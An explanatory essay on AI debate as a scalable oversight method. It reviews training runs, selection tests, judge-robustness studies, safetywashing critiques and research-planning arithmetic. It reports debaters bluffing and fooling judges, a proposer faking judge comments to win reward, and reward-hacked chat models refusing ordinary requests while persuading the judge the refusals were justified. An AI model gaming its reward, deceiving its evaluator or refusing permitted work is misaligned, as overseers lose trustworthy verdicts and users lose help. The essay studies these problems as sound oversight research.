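One of these programs had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and its formula was wrong. In a weak critique, the critic checked the case of two points attached to a centre and got the same value as the formula (6), which left the judge's score at 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic wrongly gave the correct value as 4, and the score fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one of the points, and each further attempt takes two steps and reaches the other point half the time,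 which adds four steps on average. The critic was right that the formula fails in this case, but the calculation that convinced the judge was also wrong, and the selection still favoured it.

A follow-up analysis posted with the study suggests another reason for the null result. Extra critiques helped a lot when they made the average score for each answer more reliable, but using them to find the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

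The test was also expensive for an imitation. With rebuttals, each question took more than 50,000 calls to the debating model and cost about $500.

### A better proposer and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems. This was the run in which the proposer's answers improved while the critic learned to fool the judge. Before training, the model could already solve most of the problems and judge answers to them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Because of that limit, some of the gain in accuracy may have come from the model learning to reason briefly.

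The proposer can keep improving as long as the judge favours correct answers on average, and the judge's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it still does. The DeepMind team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge approves, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it approves and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then

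MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that approves correct and wrong answers at the same rate scores 0. The following invented figures assume that 60 of 100 answers are correct.

| Judge | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% | 76% | 0.50 |
| After the critic learns to fool it | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.21 |
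| After the proposer learns to fool it | 98% | 95% | 61% | 0.08 |

The judge in the second row has the lowest accuracy, but it still approves correct answers 15 percentage points more often than wrong ones, which gives the proposer an incentive to be correct. In the third row, the difference is only three points. The kind of error also matters, because a critic that bluffs makes the judge withhold rewards from good answers, while a proposer that bluffs gets rewards for bad ones.

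If a developer deploys only the proposer, the result that matters is the proposer's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, and compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts.

The judge's record still matters for two reasons. First, if the judge keeps treating correct and wrong answers more alike, the proposer will eventually learn little except how to persuade. A developer without an answer key would need a sample of questions with known answers to detect this, whether from the proposer's accuracy or the judge's record. Second, a developer may also want to run full debates after training to catch bad behaviour in a deployed system, and a critic that has learned to bluff would be of little use for that. The run by Wells and colleagues is therefore encouraging about debate as a way to train a proposer,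 but it gives no reason to trust the judge's verdicts on debates between the trained debaters.

### Google DeepMind's training runs

Google DeepMind's August 2026 study used a harder set of competition problems and a more capable model. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

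The same model played proposer and critic under different instructions. In each role it could reason privately before writing the text that its opponent and the judge would see. Training worked as follows:

1. The software picks one turn of the debate at random, either the answer or the critique.
2. The model writes several alternatives for that turn.
3. Each alternative leads to its own complete debate, and the judge votes on it eight times.
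4. If six votes accept the answer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
5. The algorithm reinforces the alternatives that earned more than the others.

The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, regardless of how good the reasoning was. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to measure results but not to calculate these rewards. For comparison, they trained one proposer with no critic and another whose reward came from the answer key.

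| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the answer | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the answer and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate raised the peak by 2.1 points. The answer key, which marks roughly the best result a judge could hope to match, raised it by 4.7 points. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

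This percentage is less certain than it looks. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits and instructions, and the figure without a critic pools three, but only one run used the answer key. If that run had peaked one point higher, the percentage would have been about 37%; one point lower, and it would have been about 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

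They consider the small difference in peaks less important than what happened afterwards. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With one, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the judge's MCC held steady for much longer. On a task with no answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at that point.

The proposer without a critic had learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

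In one problem, a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9 to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch and answered 128. It also made up comments from "Bob", who could find no flaws, and from a judge who praised the logic. The real judge accepted the answer. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch too.

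The proposer trained with a critic did not end up using these tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Debate took longer to reach its peak. The team made each update a quarter of the usual size to keep training stable, and trained the proposer on only half of each batch.

Irving and colleagues feared in 2018 that self-play might cycle between honesty and lying. Kenton and colleagues played proposers against critics from nearby stages of training. Both roles improved early and then levelled off, with no clear sign of a cycle.

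### Limits on the critic

Debate worked in these runs only because Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. They report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The critic also benefits from moving second, since it can adapt its attack to the answer, while the proposer must write an answer that survives any attack.

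Penalties for critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words prevented the collapse, and all three limits gave similar accuracy. Some short critiques were very good. In one debate, the proposer derived a lower bound for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in a few sentences that the quantity could not, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. Other short critiques relied on bold type and capital letters, or quibbled about the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless somebody limits the critic. They also acknowledge that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

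Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct answers and raise only serious flaws. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it got no reward for agreeing. The reward also overrode bad instructions. When the team told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, it did so at first, but training brought it back to about the usual peak accuracy. As Kenton and colleagues say, this is a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

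In a separate experiment, the team kept the proposer fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic became reasonably good at saying whether an answer was right when that was all it had to do, but it improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the right verdict. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues looked for in 2022 between detecting a flaw and communicating it to someone else. The judge may have been part of the problem, though, because its votes were noisy and it may have tended not to change its verdict.

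### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with a deliberately weakened judge. It could not reason before answering and had to explain its verdict in fewer than 50 words, so it had little chance of solving the problems itself. They also added a version in which the proposer replied to the critique.

The weakened judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy both held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. Adding the rebuttal brought the proposer's accuracy almost to its level with the standard judge and one critique. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal made no difference, apparently because that judge was already holding up well.

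The arguments were often poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. In one debate, the critic urged the judge to examine a derivative but didn't name an error. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained why it had used it, and the judge correctly accepted the proposer's answer. A reply can apparently help a weak judge dismiss a bluff, even if neither side argues well.

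### Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes

Selection and other tests on untrained models gave results on most of the questions that the training runs later addressed.

| Question | Without training | In the DeepMind training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a proposer exploit a judge that has no critic's help? | Yes, on programming problems | Yes |
| Does a critic make the proposer more accurate? | Generally yes | Yes, slightly at the peak and much more later |
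| Does the critic itself need to improve? | No measurable benefit | Apparently yes |
| Does a rebuttal help? | Mixed | Yes with a weakened judge, no with the standard one |
| Will the critic learn to fool the judge? | No clear sign | Yes, unless something limits it |

The findings conflict most directly over the critic. Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic did as well as an optimised one. But in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic (one that did not learn) did no better than training with no critic, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

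The difference probably arises because training lets the proposer learn, over many updates, which mistakes a fixed critic misses. Selecting among 50 answers to one question involves no such learning. Arcadia Alignment anticipated this and suggested that a better critic might matter only once the proposer had begun to exploit the prompted one.

Arcadia Alignment also scored each answer by its average result over a large pool of critiques, whereas Google DeepMind's usual method gives each answer only one critique. Arcadia's follow-up found that this averaging was very helpful. A frozen critic might do better in training if it could criticise every answer several times.

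Other differences make the conflict hard to interpret. Arcadia Alignment used programs, puzzles and formal proofs, while Google DeepMind used mathematics problems with short final answers. Arcadia Alignment's critic was the same model as its proposer and was told never to concede. Kenton and colleagues don't identify their frozen critic, so it may have been weaker than the proposer or more willing to agree. They also give no figures for these runs and report them together with runs that allowed draws. The results make it risky to skip training the critic on the basis of a selection test that showed no benefit, but they don't show that a fixed critic always fails.

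The conflict also bears on Arcadia Alignment's claim that success under selection is necessary but not sufficient for success in training. The frozen critics suggest it is not sufficient, because a prompted critic passed the selection test and then apparently failed in training. But it looks doubtful that success under selection is necessary. Optimising the critic showed no benefit under selection, yet training the critic seems to have been essential. A developer who required success under selection would have dropped critic training.

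The results on rebuttals conflict less than they first appear to. Removing later speeches left nearly all verdicts unchanged in a test with untrained debaters, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal warned in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that this did not measure the speeches' value in training. Their successful judges could reason and usually checked the critic's claims. Google DeepMind's standard judge could reason too, and rebuttals did not help it either. Arcadia Alignment's judge gave one-word verdicts, which makes it more like the weakened judge, and rebuttals did help it on two of the three tasks. Whether the judge can reason may therefore predict the value of a rebuttal better than whether the debaters have trained. One result counts against this explanation. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about the programming problems, accuracy with a critique or a rebuttal hardly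 changed, so the rebuttal seems to have added about as much as before. Debate's advantage over the judge alone shrank because the judge became more accurate at selecting answers without help.

The worst failure in training was a critic that bluffs on every problem, and selection was less able to reveal this than any other failure. Selection works on one question at a time and can choose only from what the prompted model already writes. The model was prompted to write no more than three paragraphs, so the critic could not learn through selection that longer critiques win.

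Google DeepMind has some evidence that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When the reward came from a judge, the proposer earned nearly as much on new problems as on its training problems, but the gap was much larger when the reward came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a test that treats each question separately will underestimate reward hacking in particular.

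Testing untrained models also can't measure the benefit that Kenton and colleagues value most, which is that accuracy did not fall later in training. Their 2024 experiments with prompted models had found little benefit from debate when the judge could see everything. Those experiments measured something like the start of a training run, when no model had yet learned to fool the judge, so a critic had little to prevent.

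In training runs, Wells and colleagues saw the judge get worse under debate, while Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw it hold steady. Kenton and colleagues point to their harder problems, more capable models and training of all the model's parameters to explain the difference. The word limit may matter as much, since their critic also fooled the judge when it had no limit. Both studies used math problems with known answers. A proposer can get such a problem right for the wrong reasons, so a judge who finds a flaw may still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. Neither study shows how debate training would work on a research proposal or a long piece of software.

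A full training run can also fail without revealing much about the protocol. Guan and Hou also tried prover-estimator debate with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and saw no lasting improvement. They argue that scale is not the only problem, but their smallest prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave each a probability close to 50%. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. These debaters could not yet break down a claim or judge the pieces, so the trial could not show whether more capable debaters would have learned to be honest. Google DeepMind's results are more informative about debate, in large part because its model could already solve and criticise many of its problems before training.

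## Why progress on a component can mislead

Success on a single component can be as uninformative about a protocol as a training run that fails with weak models. The table compares six milestones with the results of testing a whole protocol. The third column gives the hope behind each piece of work, often less cautiously than the researchers stated it.

| Component | Milestone | What it seemed to promise | What a test of the protocol showed |
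|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Wu and colleagues' model combined partial summaries into summaries of whole books (2021) | People can supervise tasks too long for them to judge whole | No test linked the two |
| Citation | Raters found about 80% of GopherCite's factual answers plausible and supported (2022) | Debaters can support claims with evidence a judge can check | No test linked the two; later debates used other models and a text-matching check |
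| Critique | People found about 50% more flaws with a model's help (2022) | Critics will help judges reward correct answers | With other, untrained critics, debate helped three of five judges |
| Calibration | A judge trained on human verdicts gave better probabilities (2024) | A calibrated judge will give debaters useful rewards | Accuracy rose by 4 points, but no test linked this to calibration |
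| Persuasion | Training raised the ratings of Claude 2 debaters (2023) | Judges will become more accurate | No clear relation here; a positive one in later studies with hidden texts; little difference when the judge saw everything |
| Critique | A prompted critic did as well as an optimised one when researchers selected among outputs (2026) | The critic does not need training | In training runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than none |

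For half of these milestones, nobody ran a test that could link the component to the protocol. Critique and persuasion helped only under certain conditions, and the selection result was the opposite of what was expected.

### What a milestone measures

A milestone may measure a quality that is close to the one that matters but not the same. For example, raters judged far more of GopherCite's TruthfulQA answers to be supported than were truthful and informative.

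The two qualities can still improve together. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small chat model, to quote more from reliable text like that found in Wikipedia. The model's answers to TruthfulQA questions became more truthful, although the training rewarded only quoting. They also became slightly less informative, apparently because the model declined to answer more often. Better quoting is therefore some evidence of better answers, but the share of answers that are supported does not estimate the share that are true.

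Other milestones measure one participant's skill when the protocol depends on a difference between two. In one of Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic helped a weaker judge much more than a stronger one. The difference also has to be in the relevant skill. In all five of their pairs, the debater could solve more problems than the judge, but a bigger lead did not mean a bigger benefit from debate. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen debater solved 73.7% and its judge 65.2%, a lead of 8.5 points, and debate helped. The smaller Qwen debater led its judge by 13.2 points, but debate had no effect. That debater was barely better than its judge at recognising wrong answers, which is the skill a critic needs.

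A milestone can also be necessary without being sufficient. The debaters in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* met the team's conditions for starting training, but judges were no more accurate with stronger debaters than with weaker ones. The team had used the conditions only to decide whether to continue, and meeting them would have been a poor predictor of how well the protocol would work.

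### Judges that looked equally good before training

Tests of a judge before it is used in training can fail to show how reliable it will be once a model learns to get high scores from it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a fixed set of examples and then used the same judges to train other models.

The large open model gpt-oss-120b served as the true judge, scoring answers to general requests from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores, some by giving a score immediately and others by reasoning first. These small judges then supplied the rewards for training three chat models, and the large judge graded the results.

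The table shows how closely each small judge agreed with the large one on 738 examples. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Small judge | Agreement before training | Chat models' results, graded by the large judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria written by the large judge | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
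| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the large judge | 85.94 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the large judge | 89.34 | High scores |

Two of these judges had agreement scores within 0.05 of each other, but only the 4B judge, which had learned from the large judge's reasoning, produced chat models that the large judge rated highly. Among judges that did not reason, larger ones delayed the reward hacking and generally allowed a higher peak, but none prevented the hacking.

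Even the high scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a small Llama model trained with the 4B judge. The model was refusing ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on habits that lead to success, and adding text that convinced the large judge that the refusals were right. Warning the large judge about the trick did not help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a widely used creative writing test.

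The large judge was therefore another proxy, which people discovered only by reading the answers. The trick also emerged late. The large judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a 500-step run might have ended before anyone could notice a problem.

None of these judges had a critic's help, so the study doesn't show how much a critic would have protected them. But the weakness of the fixed test is probably not limited to this experiment. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that judges with similar accuracy before training also performed differently during it, and that more capable judges generally held up better.

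A test on untrained debaters can measure only how well a judge separates correct answers from wrong ones at the start, not how quickly it gets worse. In Google DeepMind's debate runs, the deliberately weakened judge started out worse with a critique and a rebuttal than the standard judge did with only a critique. However, the two judges got worse at about the same rate, and the proposers they trained ended up almost equally accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a low starting level slows learning.

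### Skills that improve anyway

A component can also improve simply because newer models are better at most things. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability.

The study gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. It combined each model's results into one capability score, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). It then compared the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on a safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For the two calibration measures, the study used accuracy on MMLU exam questions instead of the capability score.

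| Measure, scored so that higher is better | Correlation with capability or accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% |
| QuALITY reading questions | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| GPQA science questions | 77.7% |
| Calibration error | 20.1% |
| Avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | −66.8% |

QuALITY and GPQA, which researchers often use to study oversight, correlated more strongly with general capability than capability tests did with each other, which was 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which developers present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, and argued that many oversight methods were really ways of getting more questions right.

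This criticism applies less to debate experiments than the correlations suggest, because the correlations come from models that read the story and answer the questions themselves. Most debate experiments with language models on QuALITY hid the story from the judge and compared protocols using the same models, so differences in general capability do not explain why one protocol beat another. Ren and colleagues doubt that such controls last, because researchers in other areas have dropped similar ones once a benchmark became popular.

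The criticism is stronger when the evidence comes from several generations of models. DeepMind had to train GopherCite to quote well, but two years later Khan and colleagues could prompt commercial models to do it. Anyone tracking citation skill over those years would have seen rapid progress toward debate, even if nobody had been working on oversight.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a measure useful either. They prefer calibration error to the Brier score for comparing models because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. But a debate judge needs to be accurate, and a perfectly calibrated judge may still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

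Commenters on a post about the study raised other objections. One pointed out that correlation ignores the size of a change. If a benchmark score rises reliably with capability but only from 50% to 51%, the correlation is perfect, yet no developer could advertise the gain as a breakthrough. Another observed that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so the correlation may reflect the safety work. One of the researchers agreed that the figures do not establish a cause and depend on the choice of models and tests.

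The choice of metric and the number of models tested can change how closely a safety benchmark appears to track general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied several benchmarks, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and says which are unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, had a correlation of 76% with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of 85% with MMLU across nine models, but only 16% across 20. F1 also had a more basic flaw, since a program that called every record unsafe would have scored higher than five of the 21 models.

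Wang and colleagues had also seen an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −64% across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. Chance could also have contributed to Elasky and colleagues' rule about the critic's lead, which is based on only five pairs of models.

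Ren and colleagues' general finding has held up better than any single figure. On *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate computers, safety again rose with capability, but capability alone did not ensure safety.

### How much a passed test should change a forecast

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each kind of result should count. Suppose a protocol has a 30% chance of being workable, meaning that training with it would produce reliably better answers. The pass rates in this table are invented.

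| Test | Workable protocols that pass | Unworkable protocols that pass | Chance of being workable after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component milestone | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| End-to-end test | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| End-to-end test with weak models | 40% | 20% | 46% | 24% |

The calculation for a passed milestone is

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34

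Passing the milestone raises the chance that the protocol works by only four percentage points, because most unworkable protocols pass it too. An unworkable debate protocol may still have debaters who quote accurately and critics who find bugs.

Failing the milestone is as informative as failing the end-to-end test with capable models, because unworkable protocols fail either one four times as often as workable protocols do. But only 20% of unworkable protocols fail the milestone, while 80% fail the end-to-end test.

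Passing many milestones could make up for this if the results were independent. With these rates, eight independent passes would raise the chance to about 63%, the same as one passed end-to-end test. But the results are unlikely to be independent if general capability drives most of them. In the extreme case, any model that passes one milestone passes them all, so the other seven passes add no evidence and the chance stays at 34%.

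### The case for milestones

Component tests are still useful because a failure can make a training run unnecessary, and its cause is usually easier to identify than that of a failed run. Arcadia Alignment tested debate by selecting among outputs instead of training, partly because training results also depend on many technical settings, which can hide the effect of a rule change. Selection also let the group strengthen the proposer and critic separately. It began with questions that have known answers, reasoning that a protocol that fails on these will almost certainly fail on questions that are harder to check.

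Component work also produces tools and data that full tests need. Debate experiments needed a way to check quotations, and CriticGPT's trainers developed a way to create code with known bugs. While choosing their tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that many machine-generated labels marking answers as right or wrong were mistaken. They substantially improved the labels for one set of mathematics problems and abandoned three other datasets, including BigCodeBench. On four more datasets, including ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, their models already did about as well as the labels allowed. A training run on any of these datasets could have produced a misleading result at much greater expense.

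Another argument for milestones is that a null result from weak models can lead researchers to reject a sound protocol. In the bottom row of the Bayesian table, the models are too weak to make most workable protocols succeed, so a failure lowers the chance that the protocol is workable only from 30% to 24%. Weak models may explain Anthropic's null result on persuasion and the disappointing GPT-4 debates, both from 2023, since debates with later models and with people turned out better.

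Researchers can blame any failure on weak models unless they measure the models' skills separately. Using a component test for this purpose is different from trying to raise its score year after year. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and exempts from its criticism "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some threshold. A simple check of this kind would have shown that the smallest model in the 2026 trial of prover-estimator debate was not ready to play the estimator.

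## Choosing what to build first and when to test the whole

A component test saves the most time when researchers run it before the work it might make unnecessary. Researchers working on debate have followed five policies about what to do first, and many have mixed them.

### Five policies

Irving's policy at DeepMind was to build the pieces separately and join them later. He told Filan in 2022 that he was fairly sure models would end up criticising themselves, but less sure about the rest of the protocol. A critic or a citation system would be useful under many versions of the protocol, so his group could build those before settling its rules.

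Another component the group built was red teaming, in which one language model tries to make another misbehave. The attacking model wrote up to a million questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier picked out the bad answers. The group also trained the attacker to succeed more often while the target stayed fixed. Irving called this a very primitive example of the self-play that debate needs. It worked on the first try, and the group hardly had to change the training code it had written for other projects.

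Filan asked whether the group had looked inside GopherCite to see if the model had relied on the passage it quoted. Irving expected researchers to develop tools for checking this on plain language models first, and did not want to combine the pieces too early if that would slow down experiments. Speed is the best argument for his policy, because a combined system takes longer to run, and when it fails, any of its pieces may be at fault. The drawback is that a team can spend years on the pieces without learning how they affect one another.

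The project in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* instead ran a series of tests, starting with those that needed the fewest resources, and trained debaters only after prompted models had passed. This order lets a team reject a bad idea using as few resources as possible. But an early test can also lead a team to drop a good idea, as Arcadia Alignment's selection test might have done with critic training.

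Other researchers ran a crude version of the whole protocol early. OpenAI did this with people in 2019, and Michael's team at New York University used student debaters. Khan and colleagues used prompted models and hid the story from the judge to imitate a gap in ability. A crude version can reveal problems that don't belong to any one part. Researchers found the obfuscated arguments problem in full debates between people, and testing citation or critique alone would not have exposed it. A good result is also a reason to continue. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael took the student debates as evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough, though he noted that the student debates covered only one kind of task.

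*Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning uncertain projects, gives similar advice. If one component is hard to build, researchers can temporarily replace it with a "cheating" version, such as one that looks up the answers, to see how well the rest could work. Human debaters were a substitute of this kind, and Google DeepMind used another in one of its 2026 runs when it replaced the judge with an answer key.

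The essay warns against using a stand-in for the component that is the main source of uncertainty. In debate, a large uncertainty is what debaters will learn to do when a judge's verdicts determine their reward. Student debaters and prompted models do not learn this way, so early trials with them are more useful for finding flaws in the rules than for predicting reward hacking. The choice of judge also matters, since Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but had no consistent effect on AI judges.

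Theorists would rather settle the rules first, because a counterexample takes little work to find and can rule out a whole family of protocols before anyone builds their components. But the components a theory calls for can change. Prover-estimator debate needed a debater who could estimate probabilities well, and its successor a year later did not. Theory has also depended on experiments, because the problem theorists have worked on since 2019 came from that year's human debates.

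The remaining policy is to rely on the wider industry for the capabilities it will build anyway. Elasky and colleagues did this in their 2026 study, using existing models as debaters and judges instead of training their own. Few policies suit a small team better, because this one costs almost nothing and the models are better than any the team could train. But developers mostly build what their customers want, which may not include everything a protocol needs, such as judges that check a critic's claims.

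### Ordering the parts by cost and risk

If a protocol needs all of its parts, and the project ends when one of them fails, the parts are best built in order of cost divided by chance of failure, lowest first. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, credit this rule to Mitten and Boothroyd, who each published it in 1960, and to Kadane, who reached it independently in a 1969 paper, "Quiz show problems".

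Suppose part A takes 12 months and has a 90% chance of success, while part B takes 4 months and has a 50% chance.

| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost divided by chance of failure | 12 / 0.1 = 120 | 4 / 0.5 = 8 |
| Average length of project if this part goes first | 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6 months | 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 months |

The team should start with B. The same reasoning gives the general rule. Write c for a part's cost, p for its chance of success and q for its chance of failure. Starting with A costs c_A + p_A × c_B on average, and starting with B costs c_B + p_B × c_A. Starting with A is cheaper exactly when

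c_A / q_A < c_B / q_B

The chance that both parts succeed is 45% in either order, and if they do, the project takes 16 months either way. Choosing the better order therefore saves time only when a part fails.

Which part to build first depends on how likely each part is to fail and how long it takes. The essay's author would finish the easy parts first, run into a fundamental obstacle in the hard one, and have to throw out the whole plan. But starting with the hardest part can also be a mistake if it takes much longer. In one of the essay's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard task takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Dividing each task's time in minutes by its chance of failure gives 300 for the easy task (30 / 0.1) and 400 for the hard one (240 / 0.6). The task with the lower result should go first, which here is the easy one. If the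 hard task took only two hours, its result would be 200, and it should go first.

These calculations assume that a team learns only at the end whether a part has failed. If failure can become obvious at any moment, the hard task in the essay's example should go first even if it takes four hours. The difference between A and B is so large that B should go first under either assumption.

A team can often do better by looking for early signs of failure before it builds anything. Suppose a two-week check would expose 80% of the cases in which B is going to fail, and would never reject B wrongly. The team then starts B only 60% of the time, and the average falls from 10 months to

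0.5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.9 months

The essay's general advice is to check every part this way, as far as possible, and only then start building.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the parts fail independently, that each test is accurate, and that the team can work on the parts in any order. Debate does not fit these assumptions well.

The parts of a debate interact. A critic that is good enough for one judge may add nothing for a better one, so no single test can show that the critic works. In Google DeepMind's early runs, training failed if the critic's output had no length limit, and a critic that did not learn apparently did not help. Several choices had to be right at once before anyone saw a benefit. In the essay's example, three parts can each be built in ten ways. Researchers have 30 possibilities to try if they can test the parts separately, but 1,000 if only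 the right combination works.

*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews the mathematics of such cases. When test results depend on one another, finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known efficient method always finds it. One known method guarantees an average cost of at most four times the minimum. Requiring some tests to come before others can make the problem just as hard, and a trial of the finished protocol always has to come after its parts are finished.

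A crude early trial is a way around this. Suppose that even if A and B both succeed, there is only a 30% chance that they work together, and that finding out takes another six months. Doing B, then A, then the joint test takes 12.7 months on average:

4 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.45 × 6 = 12.7

Suppose a three-month trial with stand-ins would catch 60% of the cases where the parts won't work together, with no false alarms. It would end the project 42% of the time, and the average project length would fall to 3 + 0.58 × 12.7, or about 10.4 months. But if the trial catches fewer than about a third of those cases, running it first makes the project longer on average. So whether to test a crude version early depends on how closely its failures resemble those of the real protocol.

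Parts can also substitute for one another. Debaters needed a way to give the judge trustworthy quotations, and a text-matching program provided it without a model trained to cite. If any one of several parts is enough, the team should instead start with the part that has the lowest build time divided by chance of success, which can reverse the order. If B took 10 months instead of 4, the team should still start with B when the protocol needs both parts (16 months on average, against 21), but with A when either part is enough (13 months, against 16).

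The industry will build some parts anyway. If it will supply part A in 18 months, the team only has to build B, and its average workload falls from 10 months to 4. If B succeeds, the team has to wait until month 18 for A, which is only two months later than if it had built A itself. But it is hard to predict what the industry will supply. DeepMind, for example, could not have known in 2021 how well commercial models would quote sources by 2024.

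A failed part doesn't always end a research project. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, extends the rule to factory inspections in which workers can repair a failed item. Researchers can similarly repair a protocol by changing its rules, as the OpenAI team did repeatedly in 2019. The chance of failure in the formula should therefore be the chance that the part can't be fixed or avoided, which is usually lower than the chance that the first attempt fails.

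The probabilities are also guesses. The essay states that the numbers in its examples are made up, and it sorts real tasks into rough groups instead. Such rough estimates are good enough when the ratios are as far apart as 120 and 8, but not when they are close.

### Turning a protocol into a list of claims

The cost rule needs a list of parts, but a list of the debaters' skills leaves out much of what must be true for debate to make an AI system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues, including Irving, gives a fuller list. It sketches a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be safe in the setting where its developer plans to use it. The researchers believed this was the first detailed sketch of a safety case for an AI system's alignment, and the first to rely mainly on theory about training instead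 of test results.

The imagined system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking data. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre. The company has trained the agent by debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The argument rests on four claims.

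| Claim | Proposed support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
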